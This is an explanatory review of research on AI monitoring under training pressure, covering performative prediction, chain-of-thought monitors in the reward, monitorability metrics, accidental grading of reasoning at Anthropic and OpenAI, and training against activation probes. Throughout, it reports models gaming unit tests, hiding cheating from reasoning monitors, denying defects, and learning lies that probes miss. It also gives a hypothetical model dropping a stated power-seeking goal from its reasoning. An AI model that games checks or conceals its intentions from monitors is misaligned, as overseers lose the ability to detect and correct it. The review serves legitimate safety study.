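In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome, if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removes the continuity condition and gives an efficient way to find such forecasts.

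In this setting, a forecast p can change the outcome y but not the features x. A test is a function c(x, p), and a predictor passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. A constant test checks whether forecasts are right on average. A test that equals 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones checks whether they are right on average for long prompts. If a predictor passes a rich enough set of tests, nobody using those tests can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Perdomo's method picks at random among past predictors, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes suitable tests is also stable.

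Perdomo then shows that a predictor can pass such tests and still perform very poorly. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of a "yes" p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A predictor tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting ½ and forecasting slightly more. Its errors cancel on average, so it passes every continuous test almost perfectly. But its average squared error is about ¼, no better than forecasting 50% for a coin toss, and this is the highest performative risk possible here. A predictor that always forecasts 0 makes the chance of a "yes" 1%, so its average squared error is only 0.01.

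A predictor that always predicts 1 has the same error of 0.01. If "yes" means a bad output, a monitor that leads to 1% bad outputs therefore ties for the optimum with one that leads to 99%. Each monitor gives every output the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The predictor that passes the tests has an AUROC of 0.49, because the outputs it scores slightly higher are bad slightly less often.

### When the monitored party knows the rule

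Data often change in response to a predictor because somebody wants a better score. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes this as a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier and another, Contestant, responds. Economists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower reacts. In the standard version, described in Podimata's *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the follower sees the rule and changes its features to maximize the value of its score minus the cost of the changes. The leader's best rule accounts for this reaction in advance. Perdomo and colleagues show that this rule is exactly the performative optimum, with D(θ) as the data after everybody has reacted to θ.

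Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse what the leader gains from committing. A designer wants to know a quality η but sees only

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is the agent's gaming ability, m is how easy x is to manipulate, and β is the weight the designer gives to x. The designer's loss is the information lost because x reveals η imperfectly, plus the error from not making the best use of x.

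Suppose that η and γ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that m = 1. The designer's average squared error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. Before anyone games the rule, the best weight is 1, but once agents respond to that weight, the error is 1, the same as if the designer ignored x. Repeated refitting settles at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.318. The best weight to commit to is 0.59, with an error of 0.289. At this lower weight, agents have less reason to game the score, so the information loss falls from 0.318 to 0.258, but underusing the data adds 0.031 to the error. Refitting at that point would raise the weight to 0.74, so the designer has to resist refitting.

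Here the optimum is more informative than the stable point because the designer cannot change η to make it easier to predict. An AI model in training, however, can change both what it does and how it looks to the monitor. Podimata similarly distinguishes gaming, such as a student switching schools to get a better class rank, from genuine improvement, such as studying more. When the true outcome can change, a monitor can achieve low error without better information.

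The designer also has to move first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) finds that the order of moves depends on which side adapts faster. If an email service retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails weekly, the spammers in effect lead, because they have to consider how the retrained filter will treat their emails. With logistic regression and fixed labels, both sides prefer this order. A developer who refits a probe after every training step may therefore be the follower, in which case the first mover's optimum is the wrong benchmark.

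### Low error without information

The monitor from the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, shows why low performative risk is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose it reports the true share of bad outputs in each group, which is 82% for flagged outputs and 2.6% for the rest. The table compares it with monitors that give every output the same score.

| Behaviour under the monitor | Truly bad | Monitor's score | Measured squared error | AUROC |
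|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, and the monitor separates it | 20% | 82% or 2.6% | 0.052 | 0.925 |
| Nearly all good | 2% | Always 2% | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Nearly all bad | 98% | Always 98% | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Mixed, but labellers miss nine in ten bad outputs | 20% | Always 2% | 0.020 | 0.5 |

The only monitor that can distinguish bad outputs from good ones has the highest measured error. The others are also stable if refitting them on their data could not separate the labels. The error against the truth is 0.192 in the last row, but nobody sees it because the labels are wrong.

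The loss would have to count bad behaviour and information separately. With B as the true share of bad outputs, one possible objective, to be made as small as possible, is

J(θ) = PR(θ)/(B(1 − B)) + λB

The denominator B(1 − B) is the error of the best constant score, so the fraction is 1 for a monitor that can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. For the useful monitor it is 0.33. The term λB penalises the bad behaviour itself, and λ sets how much information a developer would give up to reduce it. With λ above about 3.7, the nearly all-good system does better than the mixed one with the useful monitor. Choosing the nearly all-good system can be sensible, but the developer should know that its monitor no longer provides any information.

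This objective needs labels that are correct regardless of the monitor's score. With the labels in the last row, it would treat hidden misbehaviour as good behaviour. It also fails when B is zero, so developers would have to supply known bad cases to test whether the monitor could still recognise one. Ordinary retraining would ignore both additions, because B depends only on the data. Miller and colleagues make this point about a lender that wants few defaults as well as accurate forecasts of them. The lender has to anticipate how borrowers will respond. Similarly, a developer would have to anticipate how the monitored system will respond, or compare complete training runs.

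Another option is to reward the AI model for reasoning that is informative about its output, without using a monitor's verdicts in training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its output is more likely after its own chain of thought than after other chains of thought it wrote for the same prompt. This estimates mutual information, or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

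Anwar and colleagues started with a model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. With the penalty, cheating fell from 86.3% of outputs to 26.6%. A fixed chain-of-thought monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so it still missed almost two thirds of the remaining cheating, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, recall reached 54.5% but the false-positive rate rose to 20.1%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but shows it in its reasoning, from replacement, in which both reasoning and behaviour change. The drop in cheating suggests that much of the gain was replacement.

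## What happens when a monitor of written reasoning affects the reward?

The theory of performative prediction does not predict how an AI model will respond once its monitor becomes part of its training. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025, tested this for monitors that read a chain of thought. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how much cheating such a monitor could detect when the reasoning wasn't penalised. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and tracked both the cheating and the monitor's signal. Their models are now several generations old, but later studies still build on the result.

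### What unpenalised reasoning revealed

OpenAI was training a reasoning model, its most advanced at the time, on coding tasks. The model had to edit a codebase so that it passed all its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. The model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip the tests. Both earned reward, so they quickly became common.

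Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model for cheating. They compared a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions and final outputs with one that also saw its chain of thought. Both cheating tricks leave recognisable strings in the code, so the team could find them with a text search and check the monitors against the results.

| What the monitor saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both tricks | Precision |
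|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Chain of thought as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Adding the chain of thought cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, is probably higher than the table shows for both monitors. They were meant to flag any kind of cheating, but the text search detected only two tricks, so correct flags on other tricks counted as false alarms.

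The monitor ran during training and flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff noticed them. It also flagged rarer tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as writing an empty placeholder where the tests covered little. Nobody knows its recall on these rarer tricks because there is no full list of them. The researchers report only that they found few tricks the monitor had missed.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

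For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to detect. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they undid the model's edits. This check did not depend on the chain of thought or on the monitor. It missed some cheating, such as programs that simply contained the expected answers, but the researchers found by inspection that editing the tests was the trick the model learned most easily.

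The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it saw only the chain of thought. In the baseline run, the model earned its reward by passing the tests. Cheating rose steadily, and about halfway through training the monitor's recall was close to 100%. The monitor was unchanged, but the model had begun to state its plans more openly.

In the other run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It wrote more honest solutions than the baseline model and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall on that cheating fell to near zero. In its chain of thought, the model would discuss plausible repairs and files worth checking, then change a test to make it pass.

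In Baker and colleagues' experiment, using the monitor in the reward brought a real improvement but also led to the loss of the monitoring signal. The rule for earning reward stayed the same, so "light" and "heavy" pressure mean less and more training under that rule. Early in training, the model produced clearly more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. When the researchers also used the monitor to filter the answers of both models, this advantage ended about a quarter of the way through training. A developer with an independent measure of cheating could stop training at that point, but a developer without one would see only that the monitor had nearly stopped raising alarms.

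A recall near zero shows that this monitor, at its alarm setting, now missed nearly all of the cheating. A more suspicious reader might still have caught some of it. A monitor that also saw the model's actions would have had an easier task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could succeed only because their monitor didn't see those actions. More complicated cheating may require written planning, which is harder to leave out. They expected this protection to weaken as models became able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

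They recommended against strongly optimising the chain of thought, even if this meant deploying a slightly less capable or more expensive model, a trade-off they called a monitorability tax. They also warned about indirect pressure, for example when developers penalise long reasoning to save money, or use the monitor's flags to decide which faulty training tasks to repair.

### The same reversal in a smaller model

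*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in a seven-billion-parameter model. The model wrote short programs and saw two of the three tests for each. It could cheat by writing a program that worked only for those two tests and still earn full reward, but the third test revealed the cheating. When the reward also included a chain-of-thought monitor's approval, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then went back to cheating, and the monitor's accuracy fell.

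The reasoning remained easy to read after training against the monitor. Another language model rated it from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it explained the answer). It scored 4.0 for legibility and 1.7 for coverage. In a run with no monitor in the reward, coverage was only 0.8, but the monitor was more accurate. A chain of thought can therefore be rated more complete while becoming less useful for detecting cheating.

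Anwar and colleagues also tested mathematics problems and the translation of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On both, the reasoning became less informative even without a monitor in the reward, and adding one made the decline worse. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed a possible effect of the KL penalty, another common training term, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Two models learned to cheat, but only the one trained with the penalty did so with reasoning that did not match its output. With only two runs to compare, this weakly suggests that the penalty caused the mismatch.

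### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Baker and colleagues could follow the signal because they had built tasks with one detectable way to cheat. A developer checking a general-purpose model needs to test many kinds of behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a set of 13 evaluations at OpenAI for this purpose. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor sees. Their basic score is

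monitorability = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how common the bad behaviour is, which matters because training often changes how common it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the monitor scores 0.855 originally and still does if the model improves, but evasion lowers the score to 0.13 and degradation lowers it to 0.06. A drop in the score can therefore indicate that something is wrong, but the score measures performance at one threshold and doesn't reliably distinguish evasion from degradation.

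Guan and colleagues obtain the true answers in three ways. In one, the model's output shows the true answer. If a coding task is impossible but the model passes all the tests, it must have cheated. In another, experts choose mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solution methods. When the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those methods in the model's reasoning. A wrong answer isn't a clear negative case, because the model may have used the right method and made an arithmetic mistake, so they measure only recall.

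The third approach changes the prompt and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options, and then receives a hint that one of them is correct. It follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise still guesses, so it chooses the hinted option 85% of the time, up from 25%. The monitor has to detect when the hint influenced the answer. Nobody can tell which of the matching answers were lucky guesses, but the hint must account for at least

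(85% − 25%)/85% ≈ 71%

of them. A monitor that flags this share gets full marks for recall. In this example the hint really caused 94% of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

To check that the evaluations could detect a loss of monitorability, Guan and colleagues trained two models to reason less openly. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score dropped sharply. Much of the drop came from shorter reasoning, but the score kept falling after the length had stabilised. They penalised the other model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking, and its score fell noticeably on only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that the effect was small because these topics seldom came up in the training tasks.

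Guan and colleagues also tracked two large training runs, those of o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then largely held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. Monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the largest scale OpenAI had reached, but they stress that this conclusion rests on two runs. The result doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because OpenAI did not intentionally reward or penalise the content of the reasoning in these runs.

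The evaluations also exposed a weakness in monitoring that arose without any penalty on the reasoning. One set of tasks tested whether the model would admit that it lacked a tool or information it needed. Monitors missed many of the lies. Falsely claiming to have finished a job takes no planning, so the reasoning may contain no sign of the lie.

OpenAI has since made such tests part of its routine reporting. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, covers monitorability and controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain. The commentator thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5's monitorability was mostly similar to that of past models. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* recommends using these measures in decisions about training and deployment, which would make the monitorability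 score a source of feedback.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Developers can also put pressure on the chain of thought by mistake. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model. If the grader sees the chain of thought as well as the answer, it may penalise what the model wrote there.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected office work, a small set of science and engineering tasks, and tasks in which the model operated a computer's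 graphical interface. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 8% figure measures how often graders had access to the reasoning, whether or not it affected the score. A program that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, for example, would give the same score without that access. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are language models trained to score responses by how desirable they are. A preference model could well give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning mentions a plan to cheat.

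Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, the company replaced the model's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, at least in mathematics. But a model that leaves something out of its reasoning could also pass this test.

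In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable increase in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. The exposed reasoning and greater general ability may both have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because Opus 4.6 was affected by the same error.

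*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a few hours of work should have revealed the error in the earlier models, and that two people could have built a fairly reliable check in about a week. One such check alters only the chain of thought in an attempt and tests whether the reward changes. The critique adds that the direct harm was limited because Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview did not rely much on the chain of thought. It gives more weight to the risk that similar mistakes could become dangerous once models are more capable.

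### OpenAI's accident and the evidence that it was harmless

The same critique praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect this kind of error automatically, ran it on past training, and found that some of its own graders had also been given the chain of thought. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially reduced monitorability. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which published its assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

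OpenAI relied on two tests. In the first, it checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's scores. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts agreed when neither saw it. In the second, OpenAI tracked the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

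Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. The two tests rule out a large, easily measured effect from the exposure, which one could reasonably have feared before seeing the evidence. OpenAI also described several experiments in which reinforcement learning with pressure on the reasoning did not change various properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models did. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

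This judgement depends partly on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it kept some supporting evidence private. The reviewer said the public evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

### A rare disclosure could disappear

Both of OpenAI's tests look for broad effects, and Redwood described a narrow effect that they could miss. In this hypothetical example, the model writes in its chain of thought that it wants power for itself, but only in 0.1% of the affected attempts. The grader gives these attempts a lower reward and treats the rest normally. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but may still have it.

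The grader comparison would not reveal this, because only one affected attempt in a thousand has a different score. Redwood suggested that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree in 3% of cases anyway, which would hide even a 1% effect. The average monitorability score might not change either, since the model would still reason openly about everything else. Even if the goal were relevant to one of the 13 evaluations and its score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the simple average would fall by only 0.023.

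Someone who read enough of the reasoning might notice such statements before they vanished. If they appeared in 0.1% of attempts, a reader would have to check about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Redwood's reviewer thought OpenAI's staff or its automated monitors might well have read enough to rule out this particular case, but a milder or less recognisable statement would be easier to miss. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed statements of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

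The model in this scenario might remain monitorable in the sense that Guan and colleagues measure. If it set out to do something harmful that required planning, its reasoning would probably still reveal the plan. But the developer would lose the warning that the model had a bad goal before it acted on it. Redwood therefore thinks the accident did more harm to efforts to find out whether a model is misaligned than to efforts to stop it from causing damage. The problem could also spread to later models, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

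### Rewards that keep reasoning informative

One response to these problems is to keep graders away from the chain of thought. Another is to reward the model for keeping its reasoning informative. In their study of the seven-billion-parameter model, Anwar and colleagues did this by adding a reward for mutual information. Their later work used the same quantity to repair a model that had learned to hide its cheating.

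Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats. I(Y; Z | X) is then the information that Z gives about Y to someone who already knows X. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If the information is 0.005 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the gain is at most ten percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it makes errors in inferring how the reasoning leads to the output or in judging whether that output is bad.

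Developers cannot reward I(Y; Z | X) directly without labels for Y, so Anwar and colleagues reward the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output. This has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The monitor needs the first part. The second covers every other detail of the output, such as variable names in a program. A model could increase the total by revealing more of those details and nothing about cheating, so the reward doesn't guarantee better monitoring.

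To estimate the total, the method compares 16 attempts at each prompt. The reward for an attempt depends on the probability of its output:

log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all 16)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is about 0.097, and the difference in log probability is 2.1 nats. If every chain of thought makes the output equally likely, the difference is zero. The method divides the difference by the length of the output so that the model does not gain by writing more.

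When this reward was added to training against the monitor, the model unlearned its cheating on the programming tasks and never began to cheat on the mathematics problems. The monitor ended up almost as accurate as in runs that rewarded the model for leading the monitor to the correct verdict, a method that requires true labels. On the Lean translations, the reward reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The monitor's accuracy on those tasks had little connection with mutual information in the first place.

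A model could also learn to exploit a reward for informative reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model and told it in the prompt how the grader worked. With one such prompt, the share of chains of thought that stated the final answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated mutual information was about a quarter higher than with the ordinary prompt. Anwar and colleagues do not consider this difference meaningful, and they found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases. Repeating an answer adds little to the reward if other attempts at the same question reach the same answer, because their reasoning then makes the output likely too.

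The later repair method, from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, can also help when reasoning has become less informative for other reasons. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and had then read documents about a monitor looking for such deception. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Afterwards, the model denied it in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. Undetected denials fell from about a third of the conversations to under 2%.

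Anwar and colleagues also repaired a model that had learned to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost monitorability. All these models had acquired their problems in deliberate experiments. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models, and whether the repair survives if developers train the model against a monitor again.

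### How much pressure, on which property, for how long?

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, every attempt was subject to the penalty, and the cheating it targeted was common. In OpenAI's accident, the grader saw a small share of the attempts and may have ignored the reasoning in most of them. To compare such cases, one needs an estimate of how much pressure each property of the reasoning received. A rough version of Redwood Research's calculation is

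dose = amount of training × share exposed × share in which the reasoning changes the reward

The two shares don't show how much training was affected unless the total amount of training is also known. OpenAI keeps that figure secret, so the reviewer guessed that it might be ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of these tokens and the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, the reasoning would have affected the reward for 1.5 billion tokens.

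In the vanishing-disclosure scenario, the reasoning changes the reward in 0.1% of the exposed attempts. Since 1.5% of all attempts are exposed, this is 15 attempts in a million, although the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times as high. In a run of ten trillion tokens, these attempts would still contain 150 million tokens. If an average attempt took 10,000 tokens, the model would have received about 15,000 penalties for the same kind of statement. Redwood argues that even a tiny fraction of such a large run could involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on monitorability.

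The calculation assumes that many weak penalties have the same effect as a few strong ones. The reviewer expects this to be roughly true for simple training methods that change the model in small steps, and knows of no strong evidence against it. Developers could make the estimate more precise by measuring how much a grader's scores change when it sees the reasoning, relative to how much the scores vary overall. This measure would capture small changes in score as well as reversed verdicts.

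The same amount of feedback from the monitor may change some properties of the reasoning much faster than others. In OpenAI's additional experiments, the properties examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, barely changed. Occasional admissions of a bad goal might disappear sooner, since leaving out one sentence need not make the model worse at its task. A plan for complicated cheating might last longer because the model needs to write it down. Redwood's reviewer would welcome variations of OpenAI's experiments that target properties such as the rare mention of bad goals.

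Hiding the chain of thought from every grader does not remove all the pressure on it. Training on final answers can still change the reasoning that leads to them. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from the transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest models in that series had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

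## What happens when a model is trained against probes of its activations?

A model can learn to leave a sentence out of its chain of thought, but it can't leave out its activations, because it computes its answer from them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) therefore suggests that superficial compliance could be harder when training targets a model's activations instead of its text. Whether it is harder depends largely on how training uses the probe's score to update the model's weights.

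### Loss, reward or label

A probe's score can enter training as a loss, as a reward, or as a label that marks one answer as better than another. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show how the first two differ. They look at how the average penalty changes when the model's weights change, and split this gradient into two terms:

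gradient = average of [penalty × gradient of log-probability of the text] + average of [gradient of the penalty on that text]

The gradient of a probe's expected penalty has two terms. The first makes the model less likely to write texts that the probe penalises. The second changes the activations behind a text so that the same text gets a lower penalty. Training with the penalty as a reward uses only the first term. Training with a loss that passes gradients through the probe uses the second, which can lower the penalty without changing a word of the output.

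A reward doesn't rule out such changes, because the activations still drift as training changes the weights. Developers can rule them out by running the probe on the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The score then changes only if the text changes.

The third option is preference training, in which a model is given two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely. The probe only helps decide which answer counts as better.

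| Use of the score | Whose activations the probe reads | How the score can fall while the behaviour stays bad |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model in training | The activations move, or the wording changes |
| Reward | The model in training | The wording changes, or the activations drift |
| Reward | A frozen copy of the original model | The wording changes |
| Preference label | Usually the original model | The wording changes, as far as the labelled pairs reveal what escapes the probe |

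A frozen probe differs from a frozen copy of the model. The probe's weights stay fixed, but it reads the activations of the model being trained, and training can change those activations.

### Why a frozen probe is easy to satisfy

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

z(h) = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe flags the activation if z is above zero. Libon and colleagues penalise each token by max(0, 1 + z), so the penalty disappears once the score is −1 or lower. Until then, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation is simply w. It is the same for every penalised token, whatever the text is about, so training pushes all these activations in the same direction, against w.

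Suppose w has length 1, and the scores are +2 on harmful text and −2 on harmless text. If every activation moves 3 units in the direction opposite to w, the scores become −1 and −5. The penalty is now zero and the probe flags nothing. But the two groups of scores are as far apart as before, so the AUROC is unchanged, and a threshold of −3 would separate them perfectly. If the model's later layers compensate for the shift, the model writes exactly what it wrote before.

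Libon and colleagues found that, over the first few training steps, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved together across the boundary of a frozen probe until the probe flagged no harmful answers. The two groups stayed separable throughout.

### Frozen and updated probes compared

The full training objective in their study is

loss = probe loss + β × KL(original model ‖ trained model)

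The second term, called a KL anchor, measures how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's on ordinary, harmless conversations, and β sets its weight. The anchor protects the model's general abilities. It doesn't directly restrain the activations, so a shift that later layers cancel out doesn't increase this term.

For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues trained two models that readily comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B, which had never had safeguards. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. They used either a single probe or several at once. When they used several, a token had to satisfy all of them, and they call the region where a token satisfies every probe a polytope. Some probes were non-linear, with curved boundaries.

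The study compares frozen probes, probes updated after each training step from their previous weights, and new probes fitted from scratch after each step. The last two resemble the repeated risk minimisation described earlier, except that the labelled texts never change. Each time, the model being trained reads the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and the probe is fitted to the new activations. The labels therefore stay correct, but they apply to text that the trained model didn't write.

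With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an answer actually helps with a harmful request. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to the original level. The updated linear probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it tracked the changing activations. Fitting probes from scratch after each step worked about as well, so refitting the probes mattered more than the method used.

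Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with the linear polytope. These scores come from the best points in training, chosen using the same 100 prompts, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat. But this selection can't explain all of a rise of 28 percentage points.

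### Recipes instead of refusals

A probe penalises activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. Among the models trained against harmfulness probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the points in training that Libon and colleagues selected. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained no usable instructions, and many were garbled, especially those from Mistral. Garbled text gets a low harmfulness score, so part of the measured improvement comes from the models losing coherence on dangerous topics. The models in the honesty experiments stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

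The change in behaviour was hard to undo with a standard attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse. When Libon and colleagues applied it to the ordinary Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, but the scores of models trained with updated probes changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. This makes sense because those models hardly ever refuse. The team did not test attacks designed for this kind of training and warns that such attacks could succeed.

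### What the refitted probes could still detect

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the finished models. On held-out examples, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Results were similar for models trained against frozen probes, as expected if the activations had merely shifted. Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes does not undermine later monitoring in their setting.

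The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The new probes learned from the fixed collection of labelled answers and were tested on more answers of the same kind. The trained model only read these texts. The test shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the model's own new misbehaviour. If the model had learned to give harmful help in a form missing from the collection, the probe would have had no example to learn from, and its AUROC on the old texts could still be 0.90.

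Libon and colleagues also tried other texts, including answers to the prompts they had used in training, but the original model had written those answers. The probe was weakest on MASK, where honesty had improved a lot. Its AUROC there was only 0.73 on the original model, and fell to 0.72 and 0.69 after training.

In another example, a new probe run on one of the trained model's harmless "bomb" recipes gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. It also suggests that the probe responds to dangerous topics even when the answer is harmless, which would be a drawback in a monitor meant to detect harmful behavior.

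Experiments on lie detectors suggest that a probe can work differently on text a model reads than on text it writes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, fitted a probe to text written by other models and applied it to an eight-billion-parameter model's own answers. At thresholds that caught most lies, the probe also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Fitting the probe to the model's own answers reduced these false positives. A stronger version of the monitorability test would likewise collect the trained model's own answers and have someone label them without seeing the probe's scores before computing the AUROC.

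### Lie detectors that only label the data

Hollinsworth and colleagues were following up *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which studied probes as labelling tools. Cundy and Gleave simulated a setting in which a company has cheap reviewers who are easily fooled and expert reviewers who are too expensive to check everything. A probe scores every answer for signs of lying, and only flagged answers go to an expert. The simulation used 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2, because the cheap reviewers preferred it to the truth.

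These values make undetected lying the most rewarding strategy. A model that lied without regard to the probe would earn, on average,

2 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 2 − 3r

where r is the probe's recall. This is more than the 1 it would get for telling the truth only if r is below one third. Yet with an algorithm called GRPO, models became overwhelmingly deceptive once recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%, and lied in more than 85% of their answers. At those levels of recall, indiscriminate lying would have been a losing strategy, so the models must have found the kinds of lie that the probe missed.

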